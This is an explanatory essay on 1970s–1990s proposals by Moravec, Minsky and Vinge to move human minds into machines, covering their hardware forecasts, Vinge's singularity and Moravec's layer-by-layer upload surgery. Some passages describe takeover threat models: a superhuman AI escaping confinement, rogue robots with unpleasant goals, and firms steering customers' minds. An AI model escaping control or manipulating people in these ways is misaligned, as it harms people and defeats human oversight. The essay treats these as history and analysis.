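# Moving Humans into Machines: The Proposals of Moravec, Minsky and Vinge in the 1980s and 1990s

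## What did it mean to move people into machines, and who proposed it?

Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer that runs it. Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, three researchers in the United States seriously forecast this or something close to it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an operation that would turn a living brain into a running program. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected people to replace their brains with better parts. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, thought that people joined closely enough with computers and networks might themselves become superhuman. All three believed that machines would surpass people and looked for a way people might carry on afterwards.

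People disagree about whether their proposals amount to a safety strategy or an acceptance of succession. A safety strategy here means a plan to lower the chance that smarter machines kill, rule or discard people. If machines are going to be cleverer than people, then people who turn into machines, or merge with them, would seem to have less to fear. Succession means that machines take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not people survive. The proposals can look like an acceptance of this because a world of transferred and merged minds might contain nobody whom a person today would recognise as human.

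### The three authors

Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and raised in Montreal. He recounts in *Biography*, a page on his university website, that he built his first robot at the age of ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He spent the 1970s at Stanford, where John McCarthy, the founder of its AI laboratory, was one of his two thesis advisers. His doctoral robot carried a television camera, was controlled by a large computer and needed about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course. Carnegie Mellon hired him in 1980, and he ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. He worked on getting slow robots to avoid obstacles, and he also wrote about minds travelling between planets at the speed of light. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that as a child he was disappointed to realise he was not a robot.

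In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) called the intelligent machines he expected "mind children", meaning humanity's offspring, descended from human culture rather than human genes. Citations often date his second book, *Robot*, to 1999, but Moravec's own list, *Publications*, gives November 1998.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a *Scientific American* article, Minsky (1994) pointed out that the average human lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum still seemed to stop near 115. He suspected that human wisdom had reached a limit too. His remedy was to repair, extend and finally replace every part of the body and brain using nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. On whether machines would then replace people, he saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and said he much preferred Moravec's notion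 of mind children.

Vinge had been writing fiction about enhanced minds since the 1960s. In his 1981 story *True Names*, a woman sinking into senility writes computer routines to stand in for her failing abilities and hopes to finish before her body dies. Moravec retold the plot with approval in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, as an especially gentle way of moving a mind into a machine. Vinge's best-known statement on the subject is a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Moravec's paper *The Universal Robot* is in the same proceedings.

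At the symposium, Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would soon be created and would make the old ways of predicting events useless. He called that point the Singularity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recorded John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann had only faster ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

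Vinge saw several routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent, which is what most people imagine. They might also join people with computers and networks, which he called intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought that IA was already under way and that its developers mostly did not recognise it. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped to find IA clearly safer than a separate AI, but ended his discussion of it unsure.

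The three men knew each other's work. Vinge cited Moravec's estimates of computing power and suggested that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably resemble the mind in Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which is made up of many cooperating processes. Minsky edited a 1985 volume on robotics that included a chapter by Moravec. But their concerns differed. Moravec was worried about competition from machines, Minsky about death and the limits of the brain, and Vinge about a future that nobody could foresee or control, so a remedy for one of these worries might not address the others.

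### Moravec's idea before *Mind Children*

Moravec had been describing the transfer of minds for about ten years when Harvard University Press published his book. The idea developed alongside his argument that AI needed far more computing power than it had, which he made in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). His publication list dates this paper to May 1975, but the paper itself is dated 12 May 1976. McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), supports the later year, since he filed it on 29 May 1976. McCarthy doubted Moravec's conclusions, writing that even a billion times the available processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence if researchers had only the current ideas to work with.

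A companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), ends with a mind transfer in an operating theatre. The date of this passage is also uncertain. The essay is dated 21 July 1976, with "this version 1978" beneath, and mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so Moravec kept revising it and could have written the transfer passage at any point between 1976 and 1978. In September 1977 he merged the two essays into *Intelligent Machines: How to get there from here and What to do afterwards* (Moravec, 1977).

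In *Today's Computers*, Moravec argued that machines merely as clever as people would already have large advantages: they would cost less to make and maintain, work without tiring, survive in places that kill human beings, and take over the job of improving their own design. *Homo sapiens* would "simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines. Groups with more machines per person would grow faster, above all in space, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero and a descendant of human culture inherited the universe. Moravec already called these machines "progeny of our minds", a phrase close to the title of his later book, *Mind Children*. He then offered a consolation, suggesting that since every individual dies anyway, people could be glad to see their culture flourish.

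Moravec then offered another possibility to people who would not be consoled, "the egomaniacs among us". He argued that human beings fall behind because they evolve through genes, sex and death, while machines evolve much faster through language, science and technology. A person who could switch to the faster kind of evolution might keep up. Moravec considered genetic engineering but rejected it, because redesigned humans would just be robots made of protein, which fails outside a narrow range of temperature and pressure. That left the operation, in which a surgeon replaces the brain with a computer simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time, while the patient stays awake.

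Moravec (1978) retold the story with a different emphasis in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, an essay for an anthology about space. He wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", since they would compete with people for the same ecological niche. He now gave the transfer its own heading, "An Alternative", and called it "Transmigration", the old religious word for a soul's passage into a new body. He also considered transplanting a human brain into a manufactured body, but found that this would leave the brain as limited as before. He said people needed a process that gave an individual all the advantages of the machines "at small personal cost". Of the early essays, this one comes closest to treating transfer as a defence. Even so, he introduced the alternative with the complaint that some people do not like being upstaged by their own creations, which he cheerfully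 admitted was vanity.

By March 1986, when Moravec spoke at a Yale symposium on AI and the human mind, he had moved the operation from the end of his argument to the beginning. He told the audience that he regarded mind transfer as real and highly desirable, and as "a solution" to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every field and shut them out of all the interesting developments. He did not mention killing or enslavement. Within about a decade, an afterthought for egomaniacs had become his main proposal, although the surgery had hardly changed and the harm it was meant to prevent had become, if anything, milder.

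The main texts, with their dates, are these.

| Author | Text | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* | Written 1976–1978; printed in the magazine *Analog*, February 1979 |
| Moravec | *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* | Copyright 1978; published January 1982 |
| Vinge | *True Names* (fiction) | Published 1981 |
| Moravec | *Dualism Through Reductionism* | Yale symposium, March 1986; printed in the journal *Truth*, 1987 |
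| Moravec | *Mind Children* | Harvard University Press, October 1988 |
| Vinge | *Technological Singularity* | NASA symposium, March 1993; slightly changed version in *Whole Earth Review*, Winter 1993 |
| Minsky | *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* | *Scientific American*, October 1994 |
| Moravec | *Robot* | Oxford University Press, November 1998 |

### Three futures that the texts mix

Moravec, Minsky and Vinge all wrote about humanity surviving the arrival of superhuman machines, but what they meant by "humanity" and "surviving" shifts, sometimes within a page. Distinguishing three outcomes clears up much of the confusion.

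People might become the superhuman minds themselves. Vinge said the most anyone could ask for was that humans "become their own successors". In Moravec's account, a patient whose mind has been moved into a computer finds a control labelled "speed", turns it from slow to fast, and thinks a thousand times faster.

Alternatively, people might stay as they are and live beside minds much greater than their own. Vinge wanted those who chose to remain unaltered to be treated kindly, and imagined that the machines might even let them feel like masters. Moravec told Blair that governments could tax automated industry and gradually lower the pension age until it reached birth, and so "retire the entire human race".

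People might also vanish and live on only in the memory of their successors. Moravec offered this future to his readers as consolation in the 1970s. The machine society would take along everything that people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes, and could rebuild a human community from it if the occasion arose. A passage from a book he was planning in the early 1990s, which Blair printed after the interview, falls between survival and remembrance. In it, an expanding "cyberspace" swallows whole living worlds and runs them as simulations, whose inhabitants notice nothing and carry on as "living memories" in far more powerful minds. Whether that counts as survival or only as a record depends on one's view of personal identity and on how far one trusts the minds that hold the simulations.

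The authors move between these outcomes with little warning. *Today's Computers* covers all of them in a few paragraphs: mixed societies of humans and machines in space, then a human share that dwindles to "a parasitic drag", then descendants who inherit the universe, then the operation for those who object. Even people who had the operation would be superseded before long. Moravec expected them to swap memories and skills so freely that individuality would wear away into a single "community mind", so someone who entered the machine to go on living would not remain a separate person.

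Minsky similarly changed what he meant by "we". In most of his article, "we" are people whose own brains acquire new parts, so they live longer and think better. Later, "we" are the designers of new minds, who decide how many to make and what they should know. His last lines, in which robots inherit the earth but "will be our children", use this second meaning, and parents do not survive by having children. A reader who wants to know what will happen to her personally therefore gets different answers from the middle and the end of the article. Vinge was the most careful of the three here, since he asked separately for a good outcome for people who changed and for people who stayed behind.

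### Four questions to ask of each proposal

Knowing which future an author had in mind is not enough to tell whether he meant to keep anyone safe, but the answers to four further questions mostly settle it.

1. What danger does the proposal answer? Extermination, unemployment, old age and being left out of the interesting work are different troubles. Minsky's replacement of the brain is a direct answer to ageing, and at most an indirect one to hostile machines.

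2. Whom does it protect? Moravec's surgeon treats one patient at a time. Anyone who cannot get the operation, or does not want it, needs some other protection.

3. Does it have to arrive before the machines do? A defence against superhuman machines has to be ready when they are. Moravec remarked in passing that his brain surgeon would "probably" be a machine, which already suggests that capable machines come first. A pension scheme for people whom robots have put out of work has no such problem, because it only starts to matter once the robots are there.

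4. Did the author offer it as protection? A proposal might keep people safe although its author was after something else, such as a longer life or a faster mind. Equally, an author might use the language of rescue for something that would rescue very few. Moravec's own wording changed between 1976 and 1986, so the answer can differ from one of his texts to the next.

The four answers need not agree. A plan that its author sincerely offered as protection, but that could not be ready in time, is a safety strategy that fails. If the author would have been content with the result even if no humans had made it through, the plan is closer to accepting succession, though it might also protect people.

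## When did they expect machines to overtake people, and what did they fear?

In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) estimated when human-level machines would arrive by asking how much calculation a brain does and when that much would become cheap. Nobody could measure this for a whole brain, so he started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it better than any other major part of the human nervous system, and computer vision researchers had spent twenty years writing programs to do a similar job.

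About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed several layers of neurons, which average the signals and pick out spots, lines and movement. A million ganglion cells then carry the results down the optic nerve, each reporting on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such result. A computer doing the retina's work would therefore have to manage

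1,000,000 results × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second,

which was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, and so arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain.

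He then plotted the cost of calculation since the start of the century and found that it had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. A typical desk computer of the late 1980s was about a million times too slow to match the brain, so at that rate personal computers would catch up after two twenty-year periods, in about 2028. He estimated that a supercomputer, which needed only a 10,000-fold gain, would get there in a little over twenty years, though his own rate gives about twenty-seven.

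Errors in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power have little effect on his date. Scaling up by neurons alone would have given him one trillion calculations per second, and by volume alone 100 trillion, but at the rate of progress he assumed, that hundredfold difference shifts the date by only about thirteen years. The larger uncertainty is whether enough computing power leads to intelligence at all, which McCarthy had doubted in 1976.

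### The revised estimate and the moving dates

In the late 1990s Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled up from the retina by size. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a preview of *Robot*, he took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which raised the requirement to 100 trillion instructions a second. In *Rise of the Robots* (about 1999), he reached the same round number by weight, comparing a 1,500-gram brain with the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry.

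A tenfold increase should have pushed back his date for the hardware by almost seven years, but the date barely moved because computers had begun to improve faster. Their power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, compared with every eighteen months in the 1980s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, put it at about 2030 for a $1,000 computer. Readers often attach the date 2050 to the revised figure, but that date comes from the line under the title of *Rise of the Robots*. In the article itself, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and robots that surpassed people "well before 2050".

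Moravec's revised figure of 100 trillion instructions a second comes to 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, and he conceded that this was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He was estimating the power that efficient programs would need to do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons. The figure helps forecast when a machine might rival a brain, but uploading a particular person by faithfully simulating their neurons could take a good deal more power.

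Moravec's earlier forecasts were bolder. In 1974, by his own account, he estimated the brain at about one trillion operations a second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could connect a million small computers and reach that power in about ten years. *Today's Computers* also suggested that the gap could close in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he estimated twenty years, if governments spent as much on AI as on weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he no longer counted on a crash programme and instead extended the price curve to 2020 or 2030.

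Moravec's estimated wait had grown from ten years to about forty, mostly because he no longer expected anyone to pay to speed up the work. The delay is therefore less embarrassing than it looks. His most famous forecast assumed only that computers would keep getting cheaper, without a special effort by anyone.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to develop intelligence gradually, in the order animals had, rather than as soon as the hardware was ready. He believed evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting sight and movement and perhaps less than 100,000 on rational thought. Computers were therefore about a million times better than people at arithmetic, roughly level at chess, and a million times worse at getting around in the world. Seeing and moving were the hard part, and he thought roboticists would solve it by adding abilities a few at a time.

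In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) assigned a decade to each generation of robots. He measured their computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and raised most of the figures considerably in *Rise of the Robots*.

| Generation | Dates | Power in 1993 text | Power in *Rise of the Robots* | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | 5,000 MIPS (lizard) | General perception, handling and movement |
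| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | 100,000 MIPS (mouse) | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS (primate) | 5,000,000 MIPS (monkey) | Simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS (human) | 100,000,000 MIPS (human) | Reasoning |

In his 1993 article, Moravec's figure for the fourth generation is less than a third of the 10 million MIPS he gave for the brain, so his comparison of machines with animals was always approximate.

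Moravec explained his four generations of robots with the example of a robot cooking beef Stroganoff in somebody's kitchen. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet will keep banging it until the owner moves the work somewhere else or the manufacturer changes the program. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, such as chopping with the left or right hand, each with a number for how desirable it is. A collision lowers the number for whatever the robot has just done and efficient work raises it, so the robot gradually switches hands. A third-generation robot rehearses the meal many times in a simulation of the kitchen, where its collisions are only simulated, and cooks properly on its first real attempt. A fourth-generation robot adds a reasoning program to the simulator. Moravec thought it could take an instruction as general as "earn a living" or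 "make a smarter robot" and work out the details itself.

The sequence of robot generations advances because learning that needs a supercomputer at the factory in one decade can be done inside the robot in the next. The scheme also gives society decades to adjust, since each generation has to find buyers before the industry can afford to develop its successor.

Moravec based his claim that computing power was the main obstacle on existing robots. He pointed out that robots with the computing power of an insect behaved like insects. Commercial robots followed wires buried in the floor much as ants follow scent trails, and lost their way just as easily. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only the low end of the range of computing power. Moravec also described what would prove him wrong. If robots had enough power to match a whole brain and still lacked some animal or human skill, then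 brains must have an ability that computers lack. He saw no sign yet of any such ability.

### Vinge's window and the runaway

Vinge relied on the same hardware trend but expected a much more abrupt change. In 1993, he thought greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

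He expected a sudden change because of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

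Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks Good meant that only better thinking could rescue people from dangers such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. Barrat also complains that people who quote Good tend to leave out his condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

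Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but his argument did not cover how quickly this would happen. Vinge argued that it would be fast by comparing it with evolution. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap with people like the one between people and animals. Each new generation of machines would also shorten the wait for the next. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to arrive within a century, and described the change as a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

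Vinge thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He thought people would probably not manage to write the software until the hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, and that they would make many false starts along the way. If so, the first awake machine would already be running on hardware more powerful than a human brain. Moravec's robots, by contrast, take forty years to go from reptile level to human level, which gives their owners time to get used to them.

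Vinge acknowledged that none of this might happen. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued against the possibility of thinking machines. He also reported on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer manufacturer, held in August 1992. Most of the participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, and some thought the largest machines already had at least a thousandth of that power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case existing hardware might be ten billion times too weak.

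In that last case, Vinge expected progress to stall. Around the early 2000s, engineers would find chip design too complicated to keep improving without automation, and machines would not be intelligent enough to take it over. People would have some very powerful computers and probably a golden age, but also "an end of progress". This reverses Good's argument, because if better machines depend on automated design and design can't be automated, there is no explosion. Both arguments share a weakness, which is that nobody in 1993 knew how much of an engineer's work a machine could do without being as intelligent as the engineer.

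Vinge was sure only that nobody would choose to stop developing smarter machines. Even if every government feared the outcome, he argued, the economic, military and artistic advantages of each advance were so great that a country that banned it would just hand it to someone else. His only evidence for this was the strength of those incentives. Because he thought nobody could prevent the change, he spent the rest of his paper looking for ways to influence it.

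### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has done well. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers could already perform more than 10 trillion operations a second, and Virginia Tech had just built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. That was several years ahead of his 1988 curve. Graphics cards for home computers passed 10 trillion arithmetic operations a second in the late 2010s, about a decade before 2028. However, the simple arithmetic of a graphics chip is easier to speed up than the general instructions he was counting. No human-level robot followed, so McCarthy was right that computing power alone would not be enough.

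Robots have fallen well behind Moravec's timetable. Under it, by 2026 adaptable robots should be working everywhere, in what he thought might be the largest industry on earth, and their successors should be practising household jobs in simulation. Most homes have nothing more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner. Programs that converse, write software and prove theorems are in everyday use, so reasoning, which he had put last, came before manual skill. He had partly expected this, predicting in *After Life* that by 2030 the AI industry would be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" ready for robots to use. The period in which Vinge expected machines to overtake people has four years left.

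### Minsky's enemies: death and a slow brain

Minsky's 1994 article gives no date for machines overtaking people. He wrote of "the decades to come" when discussing how to manufacture replacement brains, but was more interested in the flaws of human brains.

Minsky's first complaint was that evolution does not favour long lives. Natural selection favours genes that help animals reproduce early, and may even favour genes that shorten parents' lives so that they don't compete with their children. He gave the example of a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. He thought medicine might cure particular diseases, but that the body would still wear out because it has no master plan to check its repairs against.

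Minsky also complained that people learn too slowly for a longer life to help them enough. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures and listened to words and music, and were later tested on what they remembered. Nobody took in more than about two bits a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky calculated that memorising Shakespeare at this rate would take at least four years. He admitted that the experiments were not much like real life, but knew of no good evidence that anyone learns faster.

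Minsky's article hardly treats machines as a danger. He did warn that people must take care with things that can reproduce themselves, having just calculated that a tiny factory able to copy itself once a week would have a billion copies within a year. But he counted human beings among such things ("such as ourselves") and did not develop the point. He was more worried about people in his audiences. When he polled several groups about living much longer, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. He wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous, because they would feel that they had little to lose.

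### Moravec's dread of being left out

Moravec's Yale talk showed his annoyance that machines would overtake people and shut them out of the interesting work. He put this more vividly in *After Life*. Some people, he wrote, hoped that science would lengthen their lives and looked forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe", but long life would lose much of its point if they spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that were trying to describe their discoveries in baby-talk. The machines in this passage are patient and even kind, but Moravec found their kindness humiliating and wanted people to take a full part in the exploration.

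Moravec did recognize that superhuman machines could do harm. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that accident, unforeseen interactions or human malice might occasionally produce a rogue robot or company "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He treated these rogues as a problem for built-in laws and policing. He also foresaw companies that would understand their customers' minds well enough to steer them, as adults redirect toddlers, but he described this without alarm.

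In the same article, Moravec also saw danger in people who had moved into machines, as he proposed. A human who became an extensible robot would not be subject to the laws built into companies, and could grow into "something seriously dangerous". Without restrictions, he thought, transformed humans might "routinely trample the planet", deliberately or by accident. His remedy was to make them leave Earth. Transfer would therefore keep the patient from being left behind but create a new hazard for everyone else. If Moravec had seen transfer mainly as protection from superhuman beings, this hazard should have troubled him far more than it did.

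### Vinge's fear of extinction, and of something worse

In *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, the original version of his symposium paper, Vinge (1993) predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared, and asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also rejected locking it up, because he thought a mind so much faster than its keepers would find a way out.

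Vinge then asked how bad things could get, and answered "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility. He recalled a remark by Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology, that governments with such powers might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. But Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and he asked his readers to consider the different ways people treat animals.

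A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of jobs for minds of about human ability, such as running machinery or handling the lower functions of a greater mind. Some of these minds might do nothing except process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of the 1990s in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to humans left in the world.

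Vinge did not explain why this might be worse than extinction, but the comparison with animals suggests a reason. Something like a human mind would go on existing in order to be used. This fear applies to uploading more directly than a fear of extermination does, because anyone who can run a mind as a program can also copy it, trim it and set it to work. Vinge found one hint of comfort in Good's proposal that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but added that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is so hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

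Moravec and Minsky each mentioned dangerous machines in passing, but Vinge was the only one who mainly feared what superhuman minds might do to people. Yet he was not sure that the good outcome differed much from the bad one. Superhuman minds could copy, merge and resize parts of themselves, and in the kindest future he could imagine, people would share these abilities. Vinge wrote that this future answered many of humanity's happiest dreams from one angle, but from another was "a lot like the worst-case scenario" he had just described. In *After Life*, Moravec had promised his transferred patients much the same merging of minds and presented it as progress.

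## How was a mind to be moved from a brain into a computer?

Before anyone could merge minds or speed them up, someone would have to get a mind out of a brain. Moravec described how this might happen as a surgical procedure with the reader as the patient, while Minsky treated it mainly as a manufacturing problem.

### Moravec's operation, step by step

In *After Life*, Moravec describes a patient in an operating room who is fully conscious but whose skull is numb. Next to the patient is a computer powerful enough to match a human mind but with no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand on the surface of the brain. Microscopic instruments cover the hand, and a cable connects it to the computer. The surgeon then repeats a series of steps.

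1. The hand scans the top few millimetres of the brain. Magnetic resonance gives a three-dimensional map of the tissue's chemistry, while arrays of antennas pick up the pulses passing between its neurons.

2. The surgeon combines these measurements with a thorough general knowledge of human brains and writes a program that models the layer. The program starts running in a small part of the computer and gets copies of the signals that the living tissue is receiving.

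3. Program and tissue now react to the same inputs, and the surgeon and the patient compare the results. The signals go by too fast to follow, so a screen highlights any mismatch, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is nearly perfect.

4. The patient gets a push-button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the living layer and send the program's output to the places that the layer normally signals. The patient presses it, lets go and presses it again, and should feel no difference.

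5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The living layer goes on reacting to signals, but its reactions no longer have any effect, so tiny manipulators cut the cells away and suction removes them.

6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. The new program exchanges signals with the first one and with the tissue that remains.

Eventually the skull is empty and the surgeon's hand rests deep in the brainstem, but the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens new eyes in a body of the style, colour and material they chose.

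The procedure breaks one impossible task into many smaller ones, and the surgeon can test each layer's simulation before destroying the layer. But the test shows only that the program responds correctly to the signals that arrive during the operation. A layer might help store a childhood memory that nothing in the operating room evokes. It might also change slowly as the person learns, which a test lasting seconds or minutes could miss.

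### Clumps and layers

The surgeon in Moravec's earlier essay, *Dualism Through Reductionism*, takes the brain apart in clumps of about 100 neurons. The surgeon scans a clump's structure and chemistry with magnetic resonance, radio and ultrasound, and writes the program from the scan. Fine wires then carry the clump's inputs to the computer, and tiny relays sit between the clump and the rest of the brain. The push-button works the relays, so the simulation physically replaces the clump in the circuit. The surgeon in the book needs no relays, because the electrodes overpower the tissue from outside. That surgeon also records the tissue's own pulses before writing the program.

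Moravec did not explain why he changed the method, but speed may have been the reason. At 100 neurons per clump, a brain of 100 billion neurons has a billion clumps, and a surgeon treating one clump per second would need more than thirty years. A hand that could treat the whole exposed surface at once would have only some hundreds of layers to work through.

In the earlier essay, but not the later one, the surgeon occasionally combines the programs for several clumps into a single program that does the same work more efficiently. The finished mind would then have no parts that corresponded to particular neurons.

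### Moravec's other routes

Moravec offered alternatives "for the squeamish". One was to scan the whole brain at once, without surgery, and build a new person from the scan while the original waited. This would skip the layer-by-layer checks. It would also leave the original person alive beside the copy, which raises the question of identity more sharply than the surgery does.

For anyone who found even a scan too invasive, he suggested a portable computer, perhaps worn like glasses and covering the whole field of view. Its makers would load it with whatever all human minds have in common, the owner's genetic makeup and any available details of the owner's life. It would watch and listen for years, perhaps monitoring brainwaves as well, and learn to anticipate the owner's every response. Soon it could pass for the owner when talking to friends on the telephone. When the owner died, it would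 be installed in a mechanical body and take over the owner's life and responsibilities.

Language models have since made this sort of imitation much easier, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar example to separate simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the causes inside the system. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. Moravec's computer would gather vastly more than a diary,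 but only from the prime of life onwards, and it would mostly record what its owner expressed.

Moravec's remaining route goes through the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had found that cutting it relieved some forms of epilepsy and seemed to do patients little harm. In careful tests, though, patients who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand but not with the left, and sometimes the right hand reached over to help. The usual explanation is that the left half of the brain handles language and controls the right hand, and without the callosum it cannot pass the word to the right half, which controls the left hand. Moravec concluded that each half can run by itself and consults the other when a task needs both.

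Moravec proposed cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, and wiring both ends to a computer. At first the computer would only pass messages across and monitor them. Once it had learned to think like the two halves, it would add messages of its own, and as the brain failed with age it would take over the lost functions. However, the split-brain evidence behind this idea weakens the push-button test in his surgery. If people can lose the largest bundle of nerve fibers in the brain and hardly notice, then a patient who notices nothing when one thin layer is switched over has not proved much.

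The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl and Moravec presented the callosum route in *Souls in Silicon* (1993), an article for the magazine *OMNI* that alternates fiction with explanation. In the story, surgeons expose the callosum but do not cut it. Computer specialists then spend eight hours sliding a fine comb into it with micromanipulators. The comb has 100,000 teeth with 100,000 contacts on each, or 10 billion contacts in all, about twenty for each of the callosum's roughly half a billion fibres. The patient then wears the computer as a helmet. It supplies recipes, batting averages and company accounts while it learns the patient's friends, tastes and worries.

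Pohl and Moravec set the story twenty to fifty years ahead and admitted that the procedure might take much longer to develop. They pointed out that the callosum does not directly reach the brainstem or the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. Nerve signals are also partly chemical, so joining nerves to wires would need an interface that nobody could yet describe. Even so, they thought the procedure "at least a good gambling bet" within a few generations of computers.

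### Minsky's replacement of the brain, part by part

Minsky also began with the corpus callosum, which he regarded as the brain's main data channel. He expected researchers to learn what each of the brain's hundreds of specialised regions does and then devise accessories to extend it. They would connect these, along with entirely new abilities, through millions of microscopic electrodes in the callosum. Later they could attach accessories anywhere, and eventually they would replace every part of the brain and body.

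Minsky ruled out a brain transplant because a person who received another brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. He thought replacing worn regions with cultured fetal cells was more promising. The new tissue would contain no knowledge, but Minsky thought the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places and forms, so the rest of the brain could retrain it. Moravec's surgeon, by contrast, copies what a piece of brain does before removing it.

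Replacing the whole brain would also require copying what the person had learned, most of which is in the synapses, the junctions that control how signals pass from one nerve cell to another. Minsky wrote that the builders would need to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it joins, and how it responds to electric fields and to the hormones, nutrients and other chemicals around it.

He then worked out how long it would take to build a machine of a trillion parts with a million construction machines, each placing a thousand parts a second:

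1,000,000 machines × 1,000 parts a second = 1 billion parts a second

1 trillion parts ÷ 1 billion parts a second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

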